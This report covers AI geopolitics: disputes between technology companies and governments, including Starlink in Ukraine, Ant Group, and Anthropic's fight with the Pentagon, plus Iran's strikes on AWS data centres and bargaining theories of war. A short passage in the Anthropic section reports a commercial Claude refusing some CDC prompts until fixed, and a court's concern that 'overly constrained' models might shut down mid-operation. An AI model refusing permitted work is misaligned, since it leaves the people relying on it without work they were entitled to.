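Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the narrative of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". That is a fair description of the claim about Beijing's plans, but less fair for the rivalry as a whole. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Edelman says that some people on both sides see it as a race, though Americans give the idea too much weight. They could also make the race real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative becomes widely accepted. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the Action Plan's first line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

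### How Chinese companies influence Beijing

Chinese companies cannot fund election campaigns, and Beijing does not hold open hearings like those in Congress, so researchers must infer much of the companies' influence from official statements and changes between drafts of a rule. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI for comment. The final version, in July, dropped a general requirement for advance approval and softened a demand that all model output be accurate, but kept strict political controls on content. Companies had wanted lighter rules, but officials had their own reason to relax them, because they wanted the industry to grow.

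Chinese companies have some visible ways to influence their government. Their staff help write technical standards. In 2019, for example, the facial-recognition company SenseTime led a group of 27 organisations drafting national standards for its industry. Leaders also invite executives to meetings. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended one with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and another with Xi Jinping the following month. Companies can explain their needs at such meetings, where they also hear what the party expects of them.

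Other executives sit in the national legislature, where they can submit proposals. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlyTek, used this position in 2024 to call for a national plan to develop AGI. iFlyTek trains its models on Huawei's chips, so it would benefit from state support for domestic AI. The AI+ programme that followed in 2025 did not set a goal of developing AGI.

Chinese companies have different interests in chip policy. Alibaba and ByteDance want more of Nvidia's processors, while Huawei gains from Beijing's limits on them. Nobody outside the government can say whether Huawei's lobbying influenced those limits, which also served officials' own aim of replacing American chips.

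## Who prevails when a company and its own government disagree?

A company that fails to persuade its government can refuse to cooperate, but the government can respond with orders, fines or bans. Scholars disagree about how long even the largest technology companies can keep refusing.

### Can a company be sovereign?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that big technology companies exercise an authority over digital space similar to a state's sovereignty over its territory. He calls the resulting order "technopolar". Older companies such as Exxon and the East India Company also shaped world politics. But in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a summary of his 2021 essay on the subject, Bremmer says they worked in physical space and through governments, whereas today's technology companies built the digital world and set its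 rules.

Bremmer's main example comes from January 2021. After rioters stormed the US Capitol, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used, all without a government order. Bremmer also credits Microsoft, rather than the National Security Agency, with first discovering Russian hackers inside federal networks in 2020. The security company FireEye actually found them first, but it is also a private company, so the example still supports his argument. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) adds that governments now depend on companies' clouds, networks and payment systems, and concludes that effective AI regulation will have to give the largest firms a formal role in making the rules.

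Critics reply that states keep the final say. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, asked whether Facebook or France was more likely to exist in a hundred years. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) quotes his question in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* and explains that companies can fight a law but must eventually obey it or leave the market. They cannot complete a merger that regulators forbid, nor can they refuse to pay a digital tax. Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of its rules, but he withdrew the threat within days.

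The two sides partly agree. Bremmer accepts that governments have ways to control the companies, because servers, money and staff are all on some state's territory. Bradford accepts that governments often choose not to use them, especially when they think they need the companies to compete with China. They disagree about what happens when a government is determined to control a company. The events of January 2021 are a weak test of that, because no part of the government tried to make the companies restore the accounts. A better test is a dispute in which both sides wanted something important and at least one refused to give way.

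### Starlink in Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Russian forces could bomb phone masts and cut cables, and no other company had thousands of satellites in low orbit. Musk, who held no government office, therefore had a good deal of influence over the war.

In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to provide Starlink coverage near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused because he feared escalation. Bradford repeats an early report by Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, that Musk cut off the service to stop the attack. Musk said the service had never been active there, and Isaacson corrected his account. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian offensive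 around Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Elon Musk's refusal to turn on Starlink coverage in Crimea for Ukraine is good evidence that a company can influence a war, but Ukraine was a foreign customer, and Musk's own government had not asked for the coverage. Musk said in 2023 that it was off because of American sanctions, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn it on.

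SpaceX and Washington disagreed over who would pay for Starlink service in Ukraine and who would control it. In September 2022 the company told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding the service, which it expected to cost nearly $400 million over the next year. CNN published the request in October, and after heavy criticism Musk said SpaceX would keep paying. Early in 2023 the company restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. That June the Pentagon agreed to pay SpaceX under a contract that, according to the New York Times, let the US government rather than the company decide where several hundred new terminals would work inside Ukraine.

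Washington bought this control, although it could have threatened SpaceX, which depends on government launch contracts. A later quarrel suggests that such a threat would have been hard to carry out because the government also depended on SpaceX. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

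### Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba, planned to raise about $34 billion in November 2020 by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest listing ever. Ant arranged consumer loans through its app, but banks funded nearly all of them, and Ant kept only about 2% on its own books. Regulators wanted Ant to carry more of the risk, but Ant wanted to keep this profitable arrangement.

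On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, accused regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November officials summoned Ma and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision personally.

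Ant's app had around a billion users, but neither they nor Ant's foreign investors could help the company. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites, and the company thanked them in a public letter for their supervision. In January 2023 Ma agreed to cut his voting rights in Ant from more than 50% to about 6%.

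The regulators had reasonable concerns. A lender that earns fees on loans and leaves banks with the losses has an incentive to lend carelessly, and Western governments also act against exclusive deals with merchants. But an American company in Ant's position could have gone to court, and its founder could have kept complaining.

Beijing prevailed, but its campaign hurt the private sector. Alibaba lost more than three-quarters of its market value between October 2020 and October 2022, as officials extended the campaign to gaming, private tutoring and ride-hailing. Private investment suffered, and the government softened its tone. Although Ma did not regain control of Ant, he sat in the front row when Xi met business leaders in February 2025, a week before Alibaba announced its 380-billion-yuan investment plan. Beijing needs Alibaba's data centres and models, which gives the company a claim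 on official support.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

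Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enabled forms of domestic surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. The government objected to letting a supplier decide, and the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

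Both sides' actions are unusually well documented because Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described them at length in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

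Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Hegseth's order was more dangerous to Anthropic than Trump's. The company could easily survive losing a $200 million agreement, but it estimated that the two measures together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

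#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. Lin blocked the measures temporarily in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law she considered was passed by Congress in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Lin found that the government had no evidence of such a danger. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

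The government's behaviour supported her. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally named Anthropic a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic gave government partners access to its Mythos model for cyber defence, and according to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency began using it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law, from 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not count "a contractor's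 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The seriousness of the danger the majority described depends on what a supplier can do after delivery. In Lin's court, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once it was running on the department's systems. The two bans were promises in a contract, with no technical means of enforcement. But a model can also refuse requests because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A supplier can also refuse to deliver its next model, even if it cannot withdraw the one already in use.

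The department could test for refusals and buy elsewhere if it found too many. Anthropic's lawyer similarly argued that the government could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* answers that a vendor able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Every sole supplier, including SpaceX, creates that risk, so it is a better reason to have several suppliers than to punish one.

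#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic has kept its bans on certain uses of Claude but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Judge Lin's ruling against the wider measures was still in force when the appeals court decided, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

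On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

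The Pentagon meanwhile found other suppliers. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to rival models, including everything on Maven, the system it uses to analyse intelligence. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael admitted relying on a single model had been a mistake. In early March the department had given itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but it took about a month longer because other vendors had built Claude into their own military software. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

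Thousands of Google employees protested against the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon gave much of the work to other companies, including Palantir, and did not try to stop its contractors from dealing with Google. It replaced the reluctant supplier in both the 2018 and 2026 disputes, but it tried to punish the supplier only in 2026.

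### The two models Anthropic withdrew in June

On 12 June, while these lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic wanted to keep selling them but had little means of resisting. According to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), the two sides resolved the dispute on 30 June. The models returned the next day.

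A lawsuit would probably have been too slow to help Anthropic. Lin's first order against the Pentagon's measures came almost four weeks after Trump announced them, while the June withdrawal lasted only 19 days. The 2018 law behind the export controls also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions. Anthropic lost less than three weeks of sales, but a lab's models lead the market for only a few months, so a longer interruption could do serious harm.

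### What makes a company hard to coerce

| Dispute | What helped the company | What helped the government | Who yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 2022–23 | No comparable supplier in wartime | Money, and SpaceX's need for its contracts | Both: Washington paid, SpaceX gave up some control |
| Ant and Alibaba, 2020–23 | Very little | Control of the listing, fines, no independent courts | The companies |
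| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Courts and other customers | Rival suppliers | Neither, and the Pentagon changed supplier |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Little that worked quickly | Export controls | Anthropic, for 19 days |

Companies did best when the government had no substitute. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors", and within months it was using models from OpenAI and xAI. Officials had no such alternatives to Starlink. An AI company's position can change with each release, since parts of the government wanted Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, even while the Pentagon was removing the older ones. But a frontier lab's advantage over its rivals lasts months, and Starlink is harder to replace because a rival has to launch thousands of satellites.

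Urgent need can help either the company or the government. In 2022 it gave Musk leverage because Ukraine could not wait for an alternative. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, partly because the United States was in an active military conflict. The judges weighed that against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

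Public support mattered less directly. Criticism limited Musk's company by pushing him to keep paying for Ukraine's service. Many Chinese internet users had turned against Ma by late 2020, which made it easier for Beijing to act. In court, 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Anthropic still lost that case, though such support may help a company keep its staff and its other customers.

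Governments also find it easier to stop a company from doing something than to make it do something. An official can halt a share sale or a product release with one order. But to get a useful model, satellite service or rocket, the government needs the company's engineers to keep working, and they may resign or work badly if forced. This may be one reason Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

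These cases mostly support Bremmer's critics, because no company stopped its own government from doing something the government was determined to do. But the critics usually cite taxes, mergers and regulations, where a state wants a company to pay money or stop doing something. Bremmer's argument is stronger where a state needs a service it cannot provide for itself, and AI is making states depend on companies in this way for more of their work.

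### How different are the American and Chinese systems?

American companies have far more legal means of opposing their government than Chinese companies do. An American company can sue the government, publish its objections and pay for campaigns against the officials who oppose it. Anthropic sued and published its objections, and Amodei helped fund Public First. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, which also has committees inside most large private companies. Chinese officials often give instructions in private meetings, so a company has no written decision to challenge.

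Beijing also uses small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. In April 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary.

Washington has begun to do some of the same things. In June 2025 it took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing plants, and in September officials reportedly invoked it to keep an Illinois mill running. In July the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in the rare-earth producer MP Materials, enough to make the department the largest shareholder.

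The government's most important stake for AI is in Intel, the only large American company trying to make the most advanced chips. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his investments in China. Tan visited the White House four days later and kept his job. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion, all of it from subsidies that the Biden administration had awarded but not yet paid.

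The Intel stake formally gives Washington less power than Beijing gets from its 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary. The US government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. But Intel's managers know that President Trump called for their chief executive to resign in August 2025, about two weeks before the government agreed to take the stake, and they need government help to win customers for their factories.

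Washington's agreement to take a share of Nvidia's sales to China gave the US government a financial reason to approve exports even if its security officials would prefer to refuse them. Beijing has long had similar conflicts of interest because it owns shares in companies it regulates.

Washington's control over AI releases has grown informally. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's withdrawal the same month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, labs are unlikely to treat such requests as optional. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare,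 October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

China's version is stricter than the American framework but more formal. If a public chatbot could influence opinion, its developer has to complete a security assessment and register the algorithm with the internet regulator. The American framework has no equivalent of China's political controls on content, but Chinese developers can read the rule they have to follow. The Information reported that, as of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so outsiders cannot tell how many American releases officials have delayed or changed.

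## What happens to companies' data centres in a war?

A company cannot move a data centre when fighting starts nearby. Microsoft says Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes Iran's March 2026 attacks on Amazon data centres as the first documented case of a country deliberately striking commercial ones.

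### What Iran hit

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, and on 1 March its Shahed drones hit two UAE data centres belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged at about the same time.

AWS reported on its online dashboard that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites, while the damage in Bahrain came from a strike "in close proximity" (reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

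AWS can usually lose a data centre without customers noticing. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, according to the journalist Kelvin Chan (2026) in *Iran's revenge*. A customer who uses several zones can keep working if one fails. In the UAE, drones badly impaired two of the three zones, and the third had some trouble because it relied on services in the other two.

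Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites. The drones can easily hit a building that large, and Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

Accounts differ on whether Iran targeted Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds it unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was attacking something else. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate and meant to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). But Fars is close to Iran's armed forces, which had good reason to present a near miss as a success.

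The time of the attacks is uncertain. RUSI says they happened before sunrise on the same morning. But according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), the problems with AWS services in the UAE began at 4:51 a.m. Pacific time, which was late afternoon in the UAE. AWS first reported problems in Bahrain the next morning. Some accounts may have mistaken Pacific time for local time.

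### How long the damage lasted

The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and online platform went down, The Stack reported. The outage stayed regional, unlike some earlier AWS software failures that spread around the world.

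On 2 March AWS expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. By 30 April it expected them to take several months. On 15 September it said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the Bahrain damage covered several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. By 15 September most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they had copied out.

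Many of the customers who lost data had about three weeks to save it. AWS advised customers on 2 March to copy their data out of the region. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the status page of a database company that uses AWS, reported trouble in only one Bahrain zone until late March. By 1 April, MongoDB's customers could no longer run their Bahrain databases, move them or restore them from backups there.

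### The later attacks

Iran continued to threaten and attack American companies. About ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian state media issued a longer list on 31 March, adding companies such as Apple, Meta, Intel, Dell and Palantir. Dell mainly sells computers and Apple mainly sells phones, so Iran seems to have chosen the companies more because they were American and well known than because of what any particular building did.

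The table lists the reported attacks after the first strikes. Grenada Chronicle reported that Amazon had confirmed the second disruption in Bahrain. RT's *В КСИР заявили об уничтожении здания дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026) reported Iran's claim of 24 July that an Amazon data centre building in Bahrain had been destroyed.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Press report of a missile, apparently American or Israeli |
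| About 23 March | Amazon, Bahrain | Amazon confirmed disruption from drones, but not a direct hit |
| 1 April | Amazon, Bahrain | Financial Times report; Amazon declined to comment |
| 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | Iranian state media's claim |
| 21 July | Amazon, Bahrain | Iran's claim, and satellite images showing damage |
| 24 July | Amazon, Bahrain | Iran's claim to have destroyed the remaining building |

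The July attacks followed the collapse of a ceasefire agreed on 17 June, Tom's Hardware reports. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls most of the country's missiles, said the first attack was retaliation for American attacks at Darkhoveyn, where Iran is building a nuclear plant. Bloomberg found damage at two Amazon sites in satellite images but could not tell how serious it was (Drecksler, 2026, *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*). AWS's Bahrain region was already out of service, according to BTW Media, so hitting it again can have done little to hinder American forces.

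Data centres in Iran were reportedly hit too. SMEX, a digital-rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. Bank Sepah belongs to the Iranian state, and the US Treasury has accused it of helping to finance Iran's missile programme, but under the law of armed conflict the legality of striking its data centre would depend mainly on what the data centre was used for.

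### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian ones, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. A data centre is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but the definition binds them as customary law.

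A data centre running software to choose targets would pass both tests. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target, and a building does not become one because a company once trained a military model there. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian. That would rule out bombing a data centre to find out what it is used for, which is what Fars said Iran had done.

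There is no public evidence that any military was using the three sites Iran damaged in March. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on its bases. In DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, an Air Force contractor says AWS keeps its classified and sensitive government work in the United States. But AWS runs Claude and Palantir's Maven for American forces, and AI responds faster when the computers are nearby, so some military use in the Gulf is possible. AWS did not answer DefenseScoop's question about such use. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or about to use them.

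Even when a data centre is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. States disagree about whether damage to civilian servers counts as civilian harm when they share a building with military ones. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as one military objective and leave the civilian servers out of the calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count them, and would expect the attacker to use a narrower method, such as a cyber operation, if one were feasible. Since American companies own most of the world's large clouds, the US government's reading gives its own companies' property less protection than the ICRC's would.

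An attacker would also have to consider some foreseeable harm outside the building, such as the deaths of patients if a strike cut off medical services. It would not have to consider people's trouble opening a banking app, unless that led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers still disagree about whether destroying data counts as damage in its own right.

Shared clouds make all these judgements harder. A cloud company can move a customer's work from one building to another within minutes, and it does not publish which customers use which site. An attacker may know that an enemy's army uses Amazon without knowing which buildings it uses or which hospitals depend on the same servers. If the army also keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one building would gain the attacker little. An attacker who followed the law carefully would seldom know enough to bomb a commercial cloud site,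 though a less careful one could use the army's contract as an excuse.

A military can also run its software in a neutral country, and UNIDIR warns that this could draw attacks there and widen a war.

Governments have a duty to reduce these dangers to civilians where they can. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry, and Amazon offers the Pentagon self-contained units that can be kept separate from the company's civilian sites. But a military that avoids commercial clouds may give up better technology. Israel has said commercial clouds gave it capabilities its government systems lacked.

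### Who pays for protection and repairs?

Companies pay for fences, guards and cameras to stop intruders, but air defence is usually the host government's job. Data centres are hard to protect because much of their equipment stands outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers could take a whole site offline.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, has suggested that companies expanding in the Middle East may need missile defences. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while estimates of a Shahed drone's price are usually between $20,000 and $50,000. There are cheaper ways to shoot down drones, but a government with limited defences must still choose whether to protect data centres, airports, power stations or military bases. RUSI and UNIDIR both find that states and companies have not settled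 who is responsible for protecting such sites.

Amazon is replacing damaged equipment in its Bahrain and UAE cloud regions. It has also stopped charging customers there, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*, so it is losing revenue. Ordinary commercial property insurance excludes war, so an owner who wants cover has to buy a separate policy, which becomes more expensive and harder to get once fighting starts.

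Amazon can absorb the loss, since AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that had borrowed to build a single site could go bankrupt. Lenders may also refuse to finance new sites that nobody will insure.

Customers bear much of the loss themselves. AWS's standard contract excludes liability for failures caused by war and makes customers responsible for backing up their data. A bank that wants to survive the loss of a whole region has to pay for a second copy of its data in another region.

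### What companies and Gulf governments have changed

Amazon has told customers to move out of its two damaged regions and has not said when either will fully reopen. The UAE, which was already redesigning its Abu Dhabi campus as several smaller sites, is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Smaller sites would limit the damage from any one missile, but they would cost more to build, and air defences would have to cover more places.

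The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had not signed a lease for its fifth of the campus by September. The war may have discouraged OpenAI from signing, but it cannot be the only reason, because the company had not signed in the nine months between the announcement and the first strike either.

The strikes also weaken one argument for sovereign AI. Keeping data at home makes it easier to control, but leaves it exposed to an attack on the country. Bahrain, for example, has moved about 85% of its government data to AWS's Bahrain region since 2019. Some customers have to choose between breaking a law that requires local storage and risking the loss of their only copy. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* suggests that governments may have to amend such laws.

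Ukraine changed its rules days before Russia's 2022 invasion so that public bodies could use foreign clouds. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" under Estonian control.

The Gulf states have not given up on AI. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to create doubts about the UAE's plans and failed. Qatar made its own chip agreement with Washington in November, well after the attacks.

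### Was Iran fighting over AI?

Iran had several plausible reasons to hit Amazon's data centres that had little to do with compute. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from Gulf states allied with the United States, use up those states' air defences and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. It may also have hoped to disrupt military systems, but it almost certainly didn't know whether these data centres ran any.

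The sites may simply have been easy to hit. Data centres are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own. Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain. According to the Georgia Tech article, only four of them struck data centres, while others hit airports and hotels.

Iran's strikes also could not have slowed American AI much, because almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The war did not start over compute, and Iran was not trying to capture chips or stop a rival from building a powerful model. The attacks are therefore poor evidence that states will go to war over compute or carry out proposals to sabotage a rival's AI project.

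Winter-Levy expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important. That is plausible for wars already under way, since armies have long attacked factories and power stations that help their enemies fight. But American and Israeli forces were already bombing Iran when it struck Amazon's data centres, so it had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace would.

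## Why might the United States and China prefer to avoid open conflict?

The United States and China could do each other far more damage than Iran did to Amazon, and both governments know it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states in this position nearly always have a better option than fighting, and why they sometimes fight anyway.

### The bargaining model

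A war ends in some outcome, such as a new border. Both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting. Fearon argues that an explanation of war between rational governments has to show what stopped them from making such a deal, not just that each had something to gain from winning.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB. On average, A would get p − cA from war, so it prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than that. B would get 1 − p − cB, so it prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between these limits to war. The range between them is called the bargaining range, and its width equals the combined cost of fighting,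 cA + cB.

If A would win with probability 0.6 and war would cost each side 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Lowest share A would accept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Division that matches the odds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Highest share B would allow A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

If B offered only 0.4, A would do better by fighting. Any settlement inside the range is better for both than fighting, although they may still argue bitterly over which one to accept.

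Fearon measures each side's expected losses from war relative to what it stands to gain. Losing the same number of soldiers therefore counts as a smaller loss in the model for a government that cares intensely about the prize. This matters for Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

### Three ways the bargain can fail

Governments may disagree about who would win, because each has private information about its weapons, plans or willingness to fight. In the example, suppose B believes its chance of winning is 0.7 when it is actually 0.4. B then expects to get 0.6 from a war, while A still expects 0.5. Together they demand 1.1 of a prize worth 1, so no division satisfies both. In general, this happens when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined cost of war.

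They could in principle correct the mistake by talking, but both have reasons to mislead each other. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its rival doubts its claims. A strong state may hide a new weapon because revealing it would let its rival prepare.

The second way bargaining can fail is through a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a bargain today, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain after growing stronger. The best-known result is preventive war. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) adds cases in which the disputed territory itself affects the balance of power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 or the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. A state that gives up such territory is weaker in the next negotiation.

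A third reason states might fight is that they may be unable to divide the prize. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually balance a deal with money or concessions on other issues. Princes once bought and sold land, and Mafia families have shared out building contracts by lottery. Powell argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there are deals both sides would prefer to war. The states could draw lots for it, but the loser might refuse to honour the result, which is a commitment problem again.

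All three problems arise over Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. Washington deliberately leaves it unclear whether American forces would defend the island. Beijing has offered Taiwan autonomy in return for unification, but its 2020 security law for Hong Kong made such promises harder to believe. Control of the island would also strengthen China in later disputes. Nationalism has made it hard to compromise on sovereignty.

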